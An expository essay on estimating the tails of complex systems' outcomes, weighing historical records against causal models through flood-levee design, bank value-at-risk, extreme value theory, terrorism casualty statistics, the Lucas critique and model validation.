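# Estimating the Range of Outcomes of Complex Systems: Historical Records Versus Causal Models

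## Two ways to estimate what could happen

Engineers, insurers, bank supervisors and epidemiologists all have to estimate how badly a complex system could turn out and how likely the bad outcomes are. Their two main sources are the record of the system's past outcomes and a causal model, which represents what produces the outcomes and so lets its users work out what would happen if they changed something. The two sources can give different estimates, and for rare outcomes it is hard to tell which estimate is better.

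A river town that must choose the height of a levee has a record of the highest flow in each of 50 years. The council wants to keep out a 1-in-200-year flood and asks its engineers how high that would be. It also asks how floods would change if the owner of an upstream dam removed it. The two questions need different evidence. The 50 peaks give some information about the 1-in-200-year flood, even though a record of that length probably contains no flood that large. They give almost none about the river without the dam, because the dam was there in all 50 years. To answer the second question, the engineers need a model of how the dam holds water back.

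A 1-in-200-year flood has a return period of 200 years, which means that floods at least that large happen 200 years apart on average. The chance of one happening in any given year is therefore 0.5%, even in the year after the last one. Such floods lie in the tail, the rare, extreme end of the range of outcomes.

### The raw record

The simplest method is to rank the 50 peaks from largest to smallest and give each rank a yearly probability. *Guidelines for Determining Flood Flow Frequency* (England, Cohn and colleagues, 2018), the manual for US federal agencies, gives this probability as (i − a)/(n + 1 − 2a), where i is the rank, n is the number of years and a is a constant between 0 and 0.5. The town's largest flood is a 1-in-51-year event if a is 0, and a 1-in-100-year event if a is 0.5. Either way, the ranking does not extend to a 1-in-200-year flood.

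Counting gives a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in a set of past cases called the reference class. Someone has to choose the reference class, which could be the town's own 50 years or the peaks of every similar river in the region.

Banks also use historical records to estimate possible losses. In *How historical simulation made me lazy* (2006), Finger, a researcher at the risk-software firm RiskMetrics, describes historical simulation, in which a risk manager applies each of the past year's daily price changes to the bank's present holdings. The estimate is the loss exceeded on only the worst 1% of those days. Finger lists assumptions behind the method, and found it most frustrating that practitioners often call it "assumption-free". The sampled days must resemble the days to come, there must be enough of them to locate the worst 1%, and the prices must be the right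 ones for the holdings. The choice of prices can change the estimate considerably. Someone who held the January 2006 crude oil contract at the end of 2005 could use that contract's own past prices or those of whichever contract was nearest to delivery at the time, and the resulting risk estimates differed by 30 to 40 percent.

The town's record contains similar assumptions, because the peaks that matter most for the levee come partly from small models. Crews can't measure most of the very largest floods directly because debris and danger keep them off the river. Hydrologists estimate the flows afterwards from high-water marks, or by extending a curve that relates water level to flow. England and colleagues put the resulting errors above 25 percent in many cases and above 100 percent in some steep streams.

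Using past counts to estimate future outcomes also assumes stationarity, meaning that the process producing the outcomes does not change over time. Looking at the data may not be enough to tell whether this assumption holds. England and colleagues point out that stationarity is a property of the process, not of the observations, and that an unchanging process can produce trends that last for decades or even centuries. If a town's flood peaks have risen for 30 years, the cause may be a change in the river or just chance.

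### A statistical model fitted to the record

To estimate floods larger than the largest on record, the engineers need a curve that extends beyond the data. A statistical model provides one. It is a formula fitted to the record, and it describes the pattern of the floods without representing what causes them. US federal agencies have used the log-Pearson Type III distribution since 1967. The analyst takes the logarithms of the annual peaks and computes their mean, standard deviation and skewness (a measure of how lopsided the values are). The logarithm of the flood with yearly probability p is then the mean plus K standard deviations, where K depends on p and the skewness. For the levee, p is 0.005.

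This lets analysts estimate the chance of floods larger than any on record, but it also assumes that the shape that fits the ordinary floods holds in the tail. England and colleagues write that floods "do not fit any one specific known statistical distribution", and they recommend this one because it is flexible and has done well in tests. The skewness is the weak point because a single extreme flood can change it a good deal in a short record. Analysts following the manual therefore blend the town's own figure with one from the surrounding region.

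The importance of the tail can vary even along one river. California Water Boards' *Draft EIR Lower Klamath Project License Surrender* (2018), an environmental review for the removal of four dams on the Klamath River in Oregon and California, gives fitted flood sizes for seven gauges. At Keno, near the top, the 100-year flood is a third larger than the 10-year flood, while at Seiad Valley, well downstream, it is three times as large. Under a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a positive average, that ratio cannot exceed about 1.8. Seiad Valley therefore has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme outcomes are far more likely there than a normal distribution would imply. Heavy tails can also be a sign that stationarity has failed. Finger notes that pooling price changes from calm and turbulent periods in a market makes them look heavy-tailed, even when the changes within each period are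 normally distributed.

The council cannot learn about the dam from a curve of this kind, because the curve summarises floods that occurred with the dam in place and includes nothing that represents the dam itself. England and colleagues exclude rivers where reservoirs or other watershed changes appreciably alter the floods from their procedures.

### A causal model

A causal model of the river is built from a physical description of the reservoir's volume at each water level, the capacity of its outlets, the shape and roughness of the channel, and the operator's rules for opening gates. For each short time step, a program adds the inflow to the reservoir, calculates the outflow from the water level, and subtracts it. The program then routes the outflow down the channel and computes the water level at each cross-section. To estimate the effect of removing the dam, the engineers delete it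 from the model and run the same flood again.

The US Bureau of Reclamation modeled floods on the Klamath with and without dams. The California Water Boards report that the model put the 100-year flood just below Iron Gate, the lowest dam, at 31,460 cubic feet per second with the dams and 33,800 without them, about 7 percent more. Without the dams, the peak would also arrive about ten hours earlier and be roughly a foot and a half higher over the first few miles, with the effect fading out within about 19 miles. The stated error in the computed water levels was one to two feet at most cross-sections, about as large as the change itself. The error in the difference between the two runs may be smaller, since some errors are common to both and cancel out, but it would take a test to find out how many.

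To use a causal model, we have to assume that it includes the parts that matter and that those parts will behave the same way after the change. We also need a separate source for frequencies. A river model can calculate the water level for a given inflow, but not how often that inflow will occur.

Usually it comes from the record, so most methods are mixtures. The Klamath study took its 100-year flow from a curve fitted to gauge readings and ran that flow through the causal model. *Drawdown Modelling of Four Reservoirs on the Klamath River* (Bennett, Sims and colleagues, 2025) used more of the record. To plan how to empty the reservoirs before demolition, which nobody had done there before, it ran 36 years of daily flows through a hydraulic model and examined the spread of the 36 results. The Bureau of Reclamation had recalculated those flows to show what the river would have carried each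 year under the 2019 operating rules. Mixing causes problems when people forget that they have done it. Some engineers adjust a rainfall model until it reproduces the fitted flood curve, and England and colleagues warn that anyone who averages the two estimates must keep them independent.

### What makes a system complex

For these estimates, a system is complex if it has many interacting parts, feedback (the results of a process act back on its causes), and people who adapt. The Klamath has all three. In wet years, farmers upstream draw less irrigation water, which can leave less room for the next storm in the large lake at the head of the river. Regulators have rewritten the minimum flows for endangered fish several times since 2002. In the town, a new levee may lead people to build behind it, and the same flood would then do more damage.

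*Guided Probabilistic Simulation of Complex Systems Toward Rare and Extreme Events* (Parhizkar and Mosleh, 2021) is about systems such as industrial plants and spacecraft, where hardware, software and operators interact through control loops. In finance, nearly all the parts are people. *Workshop on Quantification, Communication, and Interpretation of Uncertainty* (Whitaker, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) attributes the 2008 crisis partly to regulators' reliance on computational models that did not adequately account for mortgage practices and consumer behaviour.

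Historical records and causal models are both less reliable when a system is complex. When people adapt, the system changes, and the record describes one that no longer exists. A causal model must also represent this adaptation correctly, and it is usually the part that modellers know least about.

### Calibration and validation

Some inputs to a causal model are always poorly known. Modellers calibrate the model by tuning these inputs until its output matches past observations. A well-calibrated model's curve runs through the data because the modeller tuned it to do so, which makes the close fit less impressive than it looks.

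A model can fit the historical record and still be wrong about what would happen if the system changed. Suppose the town's engineers have two models. In the first, 60 percent of storm rain runs off into the river and the dam lets 80 percent of the resulting peak through, so the peak at the town is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of what it would be with full runoff and no dam. In the second, 50 percent runs off and the dam lets 96 percent through, which also gives 0.48, so both models match the 50 peaks equally well. If the dam were removed, floods would be 25 percent higher according to the first model and about 4 percent higher according to the second. More years of peaks at the town would not help the engineers choose between the models while the dam is in place.

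Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, use the term nonuniqueness for this problem, in which more than one model construction can produce the same output. Two errors can also cancel each other out, making a faulty model appear correct. Philosophers still disagree about whether data used to tune a model can also support it. Werndl (2016), in *Calibration and Confirmation in Geophysical Models*, finds that the answer depends on the framework one adopts. The answer hardly matters for the dam, because the data would support both models equally.

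Validation means testing a model's answers against observations not used to build or tune it. In the simplest form, the engineers tune the model on the first 30 years of data and test it on the last 20. Oreskes and colleagues observe that modellers almost always get a poor match at first and then adjust the model again, which turns the test into more calibration. Even a good match would not show that the model can predict the effects of removing the dam, because the dam was also standing during the last 20 years. Klemeš (1986), in *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models*, concluded that the test should be as hard as the task. For instance, a model meant for a wetter climate should be tuned on dry years and tested on wet ones. A model of dam removal needs to be tested against an actual removal, or something close to one. Only a test like that can show that a what-if answer deserves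 trust, and Klemeš considered even full success necessary but not sufficient for an adequate model.

Such tests are scarce, for reasons that apply well beyond rivers. *HEC-RAS Sediment Simulation of a Snake River Dam Removal Alternative*, by Gibson and Nygaard, models where sediment would go if the US government breached four dams on the lower Snake River. Gibson and Nygaard were unusually lucky to have data from 1992, when managers lowered one of the reservoirs by 34 feet as an experiment. The model reproduced the erosion in the upper part of the reservoir's delta but underestimated it in the deepest deposits. However, they had tuned the model's erosion settings to this same event, which made the calibration far more relevant but left them without an independent test.

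Bennett and colleagues checked their Klamath model against observed reservoir levels only within the normal operating range, and they chose the unmeasured inflows to make the levels match. The plan was to drain Iron Gate more than 100 feet below that range. The dams were removed in 2024, so the model's predictions can now be compared with what happened. According to USGS's *Klamath Dam Removal Studies*, planners expected a third to two thirds of the 13 to 15 million cubic yards of stored sediment to wash downstream, and the agency is measuring the river before, during and after removal.

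### The dispute

The case against relying on causal models starts from that scarcity. Oreskes and colleagues argue that nobody can validate a numerical model of a natural system, meaning establish that it represents the real processes. Such systems are open, their inputs are never fully known, and a model's agreement with past data may be no more than what they call "forced empirical adequacy". They think models are useful mainly as aids to thinking. A base rate may be crude, but anyone can check it by recounting the events. A defender of the record can add that a flood peak reflects every cause at work that year, including those nobody had thought of, while a model contains only the causes its builders put in. Whitaker and colleagues note that computational models had predicted that the Fukushima nuclear plant and its sea walls could withstand a variety of worst cases.

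Parhizkar and Mosleh argue that the outcomes people most need to know about have often never happened, and that counting past outcomes can't identify the path to them. Doing so requires a causal model, with data used to set its parameters and test it. A model also lets engineers trace a failure to its causes and address them. Relying on past records without modeling the dam still involves a causal assumption. If a council designs the levee from the 50 peaks and the dam is then removed, it has assumed that the removal makes no difference, which is also untested.

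People disagree partly about how much to require of a model. *Testing ecological models* (Rykiel 1996) defines validation as showing that a model meets stated performance requirements for its intended use, not that it is true. A levee designer, for example, may need only the direction and rough size of a change. This standard is reasonable, but the model's performance still has to be checked under conditions like those of its intended use, and no such observations exist before a first dam removal. The Klamath planners went ahead without them, proposing to help willing owners move or raise the 36 habitable buildings in the new 100-year floodplain. Two of those buildings were included only because of the model's predictions.

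## What a limited record can show about rare events

The river town's council has 50 annual flood peaks and wants to know about the 1-in-200-year flood. The probability that any one year has no flood that large is 0.995. If the years are independent, the probability that all 50 have none is 0.995^50, or about 78 percent. A record without such a flood is therefore normal and gives the council little reassurance. By the same calculation, a levee built to exactly the height of the 1-in-200-year flood would have about a 22 percent chance of being overtopped in its first 50 years.

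### When nothing has happened yet

Suppose the council also worries about a flood high enough to carry away the bridge, and no such flood has occurred in the 50 years on record. If the chance of one in any year is p, the probability of 50 years without one is (1 − p)^50, which equals 5 percent when p is 5.8 percent. For any larger p, 50 years without such a flood would have been less than 5 percent likely, so 5.8 percent is the upper limit on p at 95 percent confidence.

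When p is small, the limit is close to 3/n, where n is the number of trials without an event, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it whenever a colleague reports a complication rate of zero. For the town, the rule gives 3/50, or 6 percent, so its 50 clean years are compatible with losing the bridge about once every 17 years. The town would need about 600 clean years to bring the limit down to 0.5 percent.

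The limit is an upper bound on the risk, and treating it as an estimate can mislead. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent for X-rays that 167 patients received without a serious reaction. The rule of three puts the risk at up to 1.8 percent, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a distribution of beliefs about the risk held before seeing the data. A prior that treats every risk from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely hardly changes the limit, but other priors that statisticians also call noninformative can bring it arbitrarily close to zero. A prior centred on the old agent's risk gave 0.11 percent. With no events in the data, the result depends heavily on what the analyst believed beforehand.

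A high limit can also make a risk look smaller. Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives and no false positives. Using the rule of three's limit as the false-positive rate gave her a 1.8 percent chance of having the disorder, while using a prior informed by medical experts gave 5.3 percent.

### How well the record locates a quantile

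Banks have more data than river towns, but they too have few extreme events on record. Many banks report a value at risk (VaR), the loss they should meet or exceed only with a stated probability. Losses should exceed a 99% VaR on only 1 percent of days. Finger calculated how precisely a 99% VaR can be estimated from a year of 250 trading days, assuming that the days are independent and come from the same distribution.

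The number of days with losses larger than the true VaR then follows a binomial distribution with 250 trials and a probability of 0.01, so the average is 2.5. The probability of exactly k such days is C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k), where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The probability is 8 percent for no days, 20 percent for one, 26 percent for two, 21 percent for three and 13 percent for four. If exactly one loss was larger than the true VaR, the VaR lies between the largest and second-largest losses. If exactly four were, it lies between the fourth and fifth largest. The true VaR therefore has about an 80 percent chance of lying between the largest and fifth-largest losses, and an 8 percent chance of being larger than any loss in the year.

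For the S&P 500 in 2005, that band ran from 1.41 to 1.68 percent of the holding's value. Across the series Finger examined, the band's width averaged about a quarter of its midpoint. He notes that more extreme quantiles are even harder to estimate.

This calculation requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it can't help with the levee. There is a 78 percent chance that no peak on record exceeds the true 200-year level, in which case that level is above the largest recorded peak. Any upper limit on it has to come from an assumption about the shape of the distribution's tail.

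### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory gives a mathematical reason for choosing one family of shapes. Averages of many independent quantities tend towards a normal distribution, almost regardless of what the quantities are. A similar theorem applies to maxima. If the maximum of a large block of independent observations, suitably rescaled, settles down to any distribution at all, it must be a generalised extreme value distribution. The probability that the maximum is at most y is then

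exp{−[1 + ξ(y − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)},

where μ sets the location, σ the scale and ξ the shape. Hydrologists who use this block-maxima method usually take a year as the block.

The alternative is to keep every observation above a high threshold, including the second-largest flood of a wet year. The amounts by which these observations pass the threshold, called threshold exceedances, approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. The probability that such an amount is larger than x is

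(1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ),

or exp(−x/σ) when ξ is zero. The shape parameter ξ is the same in both methods, although the scale generally differs.

The shape parameter ξ determines how fast the probability of exceeding a value x falls as x grows. When ξ is positive, the tail is heavy. At ξ = 0.5, for example, doubling a very large x divides the probability of exceeding it by only about four. When ξ is zero, the tail falls off exponentially. When ξ is negative, the largest possible value is σ/|ξ| above the threshold. *Modeling panels of extremes* (2022) gives the Pareto, normal, and uniform distributions as examples of the positive, zero, and negative cases, respectively. A fitted upper limit is only an estimate, and temperatures in the 2021 heatwave in western North America exceeded limits that researchers had fitted to earlier data.

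A property called threshold stability makes extrapolation possible. Belzile and Davison (2020) explain in *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* that if the amounts by which values exceed a threshold follow a generalised Pareto distribution, the amounts above any higher threshold within its range do too, with the same shape parameter. An analyst can therefore estimate the shape from moderately large floods and apply it to floods larger than any on record. This works only if the floods come from one unchanging process, are roughly independent, and include enough cases above a threshold high enough for the generalised Pareto approximation to hold. It also requires that no new mechanism affects the larger floods. If an upstream embankment fails only in very large floods, for example, data from moderate floods will not reflect the effect of that failure.

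No known rule reliably picks the threshold. A low threshold includes ordinary floods that may follow a different pattern, while a high one leaves few floods to fit. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) reviews more than 40 procedures for choosing it. The fitted shape parameter can also approach its limit very slowly as the threshold rises. For normally distributed data the limit is zero, but the fitted shape is negative at any practical threshold.

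### How much the shape matters

Suppose the town's river rises above 10,000 cubic feet per second once a year on average, and the scale σ is 3,000. The flow with a return period of T years is then 10,000 + (3,000/ξ) × (T^ξ − 1). Only the shape ξ changes across the table.

| Shape ξ | 1-in-200-year flow (cubic feet per second) | Return period of a flow of 25,900 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 22,300 | about 1,900 years |
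| 0 | 25,900 | 200 years |
| 0.1 | 31,000 | about 70 years |
| 0.2 | 38,300 | about 37 years |

A levee designed for the 200-year flood on the assumption that the shape is zero would protect the town only against a 70-year flood if the true shape were 0.1. Fifty floods are too few to distinguish the two shapes. Belzile and Davison's review gives the standard error of the estimated shape in large samples as (1 + ξ)/√n, where ξ is the true shape and n is the number of floods. With 50 floods and a true shape of 0.1, this is about 0.16, so a 95 percent interval would run from roughly −0.2 to 0.4. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take almost 500 floods. In a real fit, errors in the scale partly offset errors in the shape, but not enough to make a long extrapolation reliable.

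Short records also bias the estimates. Belzile and Davison (2020) simulated samples of 20 to 50 threshold exceedances and found that the estimated shape tended to be too low, which leads analysts to underestimate the most extreme events. Hoffmann and Börner (2019), in *Tail models and the statistical limit of accuracy in risk assessment*, found that the average estimate of a high quantile is too high. In one of their examples, with 100 observations, the true value was 18.5 and the average estimate was about 21. Both findings can be right, because a few very large overestimates can raise the average even if most estimates are too low. Analysts who have only one record for a town don't know whether their estimate is too high or too low.

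In December 1999, about 911 millimetres of rain fell in three days on the Venezuelan coast, and the landslides and debris flows killed an estimated 30,000 people. According to Belzile and Davison, one model fitted to the annual rainfall maxima up to 1998 implied a return period of about 18 million years for such an event. More sophisticated models gave much more reasonable estimates. Older observations might have helped too, since a station in the nearby mountains had recorded 529 millimetres in a single day in 1951.

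An insurer that distrusts the fitted curve can calculate a worst case instead. In *Tail Analysis without Parametric Models*, Lam and Mottet (2015) consider a contract that pays for the part of a fire loss between 50 and 200 million Danish kroner. Only seven of 2,156 large Danish fire losses from 1980 to 1990 were above 50 million. Lam and Mottet assume only that the probability density in the tail is convex, so that it flattens out as it falls and has no bumps. They then compute the most expensive tail consistent with the better-observed part of the data. This spares the insurer from estimating the tail's shape from seven fires, but Lam and Mottet acknowledge that the result can be far too pessimistic.

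### The chance of another 9/11

The same methods apply to human violence, where the choice of tail is harder to justify physically. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) asked whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a statistical outlier. They used a database of 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007, of which 994 killed at least ten people. They measured the size of 9/11 by the 2,749 deaths in New York and removed the event before fitting their curves. The largest remaining attack, a coordinated truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, in 2007, killed about 500 people.

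Their main tail model was a power law. Among attacks that kill at least ten people, the share that kill at least x is (x/10)^(1 − α), and they estimated α at 2.4. The chance that a given attack in this group is at least as large as 9/11 is then 274.9^(−1.4), or about 1 in 2,600. The chance of at least one such attack among 994 is about 32 percent.

Clauset and Woodard used a bootstrap to account for uncertainty in the fit. They drew attacks at random from the database, with replacement, until they had a new data set of the original size, then refitted the curve and recalculated the probability. They repeated the whole procedure 10,000 times and averaged the results. They then did the same with two other curves whose tails eventually thin out faster than a power law's.

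| Tail model | Chance of at least one 9/11-sized attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, threshold fixed at ten deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, threshold estimated each time | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

Statistical tests did not show which of the three curves fitted best. The estimate from a second database that used a broader definition of terrorism was 53 percent, with an interval from 12 to 85 percent. Forecasts for 2012 to 2021 ranged from 4 percent, assuming a log-normal tail and 400 deadly attacks a year, to 94 percent, assuming a power law and 10,000 deadly attacks a year.

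The journal printed the article with commentaries by other statisticians, each titled *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. Mohler (2013) observed that the spread in the forecasts came more from uncertainty about the number of future attacks than from the choice of curve. He also found that the power law fitted the 40 to 50 deadliest bombings poorly. When he let the slope change at 80 deaths, the estimated historical chance of a 9/11-sized bombing fell from 37 percent to about 4 percent, although he conceded that the sample might be too small to estimate a tail. Schoenberg (2013) suggested a curve from earthquake research that is typically less heavy-tailed, under which 9/11 might be an outlier.

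Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the bootstrap on simulated data for which they knew the true probability. In two of their six set-ups, the 90 percent intervals contained that probability only 64 and 71 percent of the time. Gill (2013) objected to treating 40 years of attacks as draws from a single distribution. Terrorism in Western Europe had declined since groups such as the Provisional IRA and Baader-Meinhof stopped operating, while Chechen attacks had become regular after the Soviet collapse.

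In their *Rejoinder* (2013), Clauset and Woodard warned that more flexible curves can overfit, especially when a higher threshold leaves few events. The data could not settle the choice of curve, so they gave some priority to the power law because it was the only candidate with published mechanisms to explain why large attacks are as frequent as they are. They admitted that researchers still disagreed about which mechanism was right, if any.

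Their more modest conclusion, that an attack of this size was not wildly improbable, is better supported than their numbers. They set out to learn whether the historical probability was below 1 percent, and even the log-normal interval stays well above that. The record does not establish whether the chance was nearer 10 percent or 50 percent.

### Why averages mislead

A record too short to estimate the 200-year flood can also give a poor estimate of average yearly damage. Suppose a town has a 1-in-200 chance each year of a flood that costs $1 billion, and floods cost it $1 million in every other year. The true average is about $6 million a year. In 78 percent of 50-year records, the $1 billion flood is missing and the average is $1 million. In the rest, the average is about $21 million or more, so no 50-year record gives an average close to the true one.

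This problem persists in larger samples when the tail is heavy. Hoffmann and Börner note that a generalised Pareto distribution has a finite variance only if its shape is below 0.5 and a finite mean only if it is below 1. A power law with exponent α has a shape of 1/(α − 1), so Clauset and Woodard's estimate of α = 2.4 corresponds to a shape of 0.71, which implies a finite mean but an infinite variance. Halving the typical error of an average then takes about eleven times as much data, compared with four times as much when the variance is finite.

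Calculating the mean from the fitted curve doesn't avoid the difficulty. With α at 2.4, the average attack that kills at least ten people kills about 35. In 15 percent of Clauset and Woodard's bootstrap samples, the estimated threshold was lower and α averaged about 2.2, which would raise that figure to 60. For attacks in which attacker and target came from different countries, they estimated α at 1.93. Taken literally, that curve has no finite mean, so the average would keep rising as the sample grew. Deaths must have an upper limit because the number of people is finite, but the data don't show where the curve starts to bend towards it.

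### Records of a process that has changed

All of these calculations assume stationarity. White (2013), in another of the commentaries, uses the assassination of US presidents to show how badly that assumption can fail. A forecaster in 1864 would have found no assassinations in the record and expected none in the next 40 years, but there were three by 1901. A forecaster in 1902 who extrapolated from the previous 40 years would have expected about five in the twentieth century, but there was only one.

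A longer record does not solve this, because the added years may come from a different process. Finger found that the volatility of financial returns could change by as much as half within a year, which limits how much history is relevant to tomorrow's risk. But discarding old data increases the uncertainty about rare events. If the town uses only its last 20 years of data because the climate has changed, the upper limit on the chance of losing the bridge rises from about 6 percent to 14 percent.

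Hydrologists have debated how to estimate flood probabilities as the climate changes. Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008) wrote in *Stationarity Is Dead* that human-caused climate change was altering the averages and extremes of rainfall and river flow. They argued that water managers should stop assuming stationarity by default and should use models, informed by climate projections, that let flood probabilities change over time.

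Lins and Cohn (2011) replied in *Stationarity: Wanted Dead or Alive?* that natural river flows have long runs of wet and dry years, which make it hard to tell a lasting change from a slow fluctuation. They suggested that when a river's long-term behaviour is so poorly understood, a simple model with familiar flaws may be better than a sophisticated one whose match with reality is uncertain. Cohn also co-wrote the federal flood manual, which contains the same warning about slow fluctuations. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014) argued more generally in *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards: Stationarity Is Immortal!* that even a model in which floods change over time must contain something that stays constant, or past data could not inform it. Milly and colleagues responded in 2015 that some of the criticism rested on misunderstandings, and they noted where the two sides agreed.

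If the town's floods have been growing by 1 percent a year and continue to do so for another 50 years, every design flood will be 64 percent larger. If the apparent growth was chance, planning for it would make the town pay for a much higher levee than it needs. The peaks alone are unlikely to show which is true. Evidence about causes, such as new paving upstream or measured changes in heavy rainfall, gives the engineers a reason to extend the trend or to ignore it. Milly and colleagues were right that the climate is changing, but the engineers can't work out the new flood probabilities just from knowing that the old ones are wrong.

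### Clusters

Bad events often cluster, so a record can contain less information than its length suggests. Finger found that large daily price changes tend to follow other large ones, and concluded that his 250 days were worth fewer than 250 independent observations. Suppose days with losses worse than the true VaR arrive in clusters of 2.5 days on average. The bank should then expect one cluster a year instead of 2.5 separate bad days. The chance of a year with no such days rises from 8 percent to about 37 percent, so a quiet year would be weak evidence that the VaR was right.

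Terrorist attacks also cluster. Mohler cites research showing that their frequency is correlated over weeks and months, partly because one attack makes others more likely. Schoenberg compares this to earthquake aftershocks and adds that in both cases it can be difficult to tell where one event ends and the next begins. That judgement affects both the number and the size of the largest events.

The traditional remedy is to keep only the largest observation in each cluster. A hydrologist would count three high-water days from one storm as a single flood. Using annual peaks has much the same effect, but it does not remove the dependence between years in a wet decade. If such decades are common, the town's 50 peaks may carry only as much information as 20 or 30 independent ones, and the standard error of the shape is larger than the formula gives.

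### Records that only survivors leave

Some records exist only because the worst outcome did not happen. Suppose 1,000 banks each have a 2 percent chance of collapse every year. After 50 years, about 364 are left. The survivors' histories contain 18,200 bank-years without a collapse, so the rule of three gives an upper limit on the yearly risk of less than 0.02 percent. The true risk is more than 100 times higher. Adding more surviving banks would lower the limit without making it more accurate, because the sample excludes every bank that collapsed.

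Investors, for example, often judge the long-run return on shares from the history of the United States. The US market has operated through wars and depressions, while revolutions closed the exchanges of Russia and China. For *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century*, Jorion and Goetzmann (1999) collected share-price indexes for 39 countries. From 1921 to 1996, US share prices rose by 4.3 percent a year after inflation, the most of any country, while the median for the others was 0.8 percent.

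Records can also leave out disasters that people prevented. Gill points out that terrorism databases consist mostly of attacks that took place, and that governments sometimes have reasons not to report the ones they stopped. Clauset and Woodard accept that their probabilities therefore depend on past prevention efforts. If those efforts weakened, an estimate based on the record would be too low, and we couldn't use the record to calculate by how much.

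Where there are many similar systems, an analyst can correct for survivorship bias by starting from a list made before the outcomes were known, such as every bank that held a licence 50 years ago, and finding out what happened to each. This is impossible when there is only one such system. If its collapse would also have ended the record, anyone able to consult the record will find no collapse in it, whether the yearly chance was one in a million or one in fifty.

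## Why causal models of complex systems are hard to validate

Even with a long and complete record, people can misjudge the effect of a change. Suppose the operator of the dam above the river town sometimes lowers the reservoir before a storm to make room for the water. The council wants to know whether the operator should always do this, and it has records of 1,000 storms.

| Storm size | Floods when the operator lowered the reservoir | Floods when the operator did not |
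|---|---|---|
| Large (200 storms) | 54 in 180 storms (30%) | 12 in 20 storms (60%) |
| Small (800 storms) | 4 in 80 storms (5%) | 72 in 720 storms (10%) |
| All | 58 in 260 storms (22%) | 84 in 740 storms (11%) |

Lowering the reservoir before a storm halved the chance that the town would flood, whether the storm was small or large. But the operator mostly did this before large storms, which cause more floods anyway, so the town flooded twice as often when the operator had lowered the reservoir.

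The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for the difference. P(flood | lowered) is the probability of a flood when the operator has chosen to lower the reservoir before a storm, and it is 22 percent. P(flood | do(lowered)) is the probability of a flood if someone makes the operator lower it before every storm. This intervention sets one variable from outside, regardless of its usual causes, and leaves the rest of the system alone. This probability is the average of the flood probabilities for each storm size, weighted by how common that size is among all storms, which is 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 10 percent. If the operator never lowered the reservoir, the probability would be 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.10, or 20 percent.

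The council can work this out from the record only because it knows that storm size affected both the operator's decision and the flooding, and because someone wrote down the storm sizes. It also has to assume that nothing else affected both, which it can't confirm from the counts. If the operator had relied on a private forecast that nobody kept, the same calculation could be badly wrong. The record contains no data from which to calculate the effect of removing the dam.

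### When people respond to the change

Pearl's definition assumes that the rest of the system carries on as before, which is often untrue when the system includes people. The economist Robert Lucas attacked the economic models of his day on these grounds in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976).

Those models had the form y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, e(t)), where y is the state of the economy, x is government policy, e is random shocks, and θ is a set of fixed numbers that economists estimated from the historical record. To evaluate a policy, economists changed x and kept θ the same. Lucas objected that θ reflects the decisions of households and firms, which depend on what they expect the government to do. A new policy changes those expectations, which changes their decisions and therefore θ.

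His best-known example is the Phillips curve, the tendency of high inflation to go with low unemployment and high output. Suppose firms produce more than usual only when prices rise faster than they expected, because each firm mistakes part of the general rise for stronger demand for its own goods. Then

output = trend + b × (inflation − expected inflation).

If inflation has varied around 2 percent for years, firms expect 2 percent. An economist who plots the data will find that each extra point of inflation goes with b more output, and the relation will look stable. Suppose the government then tries to increase output by raising average inflation to 7 percent. Once firms expect 7 percent, the average gap between actual and expected inflation is zero again, and output returns to its trend. If the policy also makes the general price level more erratic, b shrinks, because firms learn to respond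 less to a rise in their own prices.

The error can be large. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated how much a tax credit for new equipment would raise investment, assuming that firms expected the credit to be permanent. But a firm that expects the credit to end next year has more reason to buy now, because the same machine will soon cost more. Lucas calculated that switching on a credit that was always brief and often repeated would have about seven times the effect given by the standard method. For a credit that stayed off for five years on average and then on for one, the ratio was about 4.5. He expected the ratio to be somewhat smaller with realistic delays in investment.

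Lucas's argument is the strongest theoretical one against relying on the record alone, because neither more data nor a better fit would help. But he was criticizing models that economists regarded as causal. The models' equations for consumption and investment were supposed to represent behaviour, and they failed because behaviour changed with the policy. Lucas proposed modelling how people form expectations and treating the parameters θ as a function of the policy rule. He thought this would work only for stable rules that the public understands, and he saw no way to predict the response to a series of improvised decisions.

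Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, reports that Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon showed that Lucas's argument also applies to this remedy. If people think the government may switch rules, their behaviour under the old rule already reflects that possibility. Grossman proposed modelling the government's choices as well. How much these problems matter in a given case is an empirical question, and Keynesian economists doubted that they explained the high unemployment and inflation of the 1970s.

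### Why a direct test is so often impossible

One way to check a model's prediction about a change is to make the change and observe the result, as aircraft engineers can. In October 1993, they loaded the frame of the C-17, a military transport plane, to test whether it could bear 130 percent of its maximum operating load, and it failed below that level. Whitaker and colleagues attribute the failure to computer models that overestimated the frame's strength and did not properly account for unknowns in the complete aircraft. The redesign cost tens of millions of dollars, but the engineers found the error in a ground test rather than in flight.

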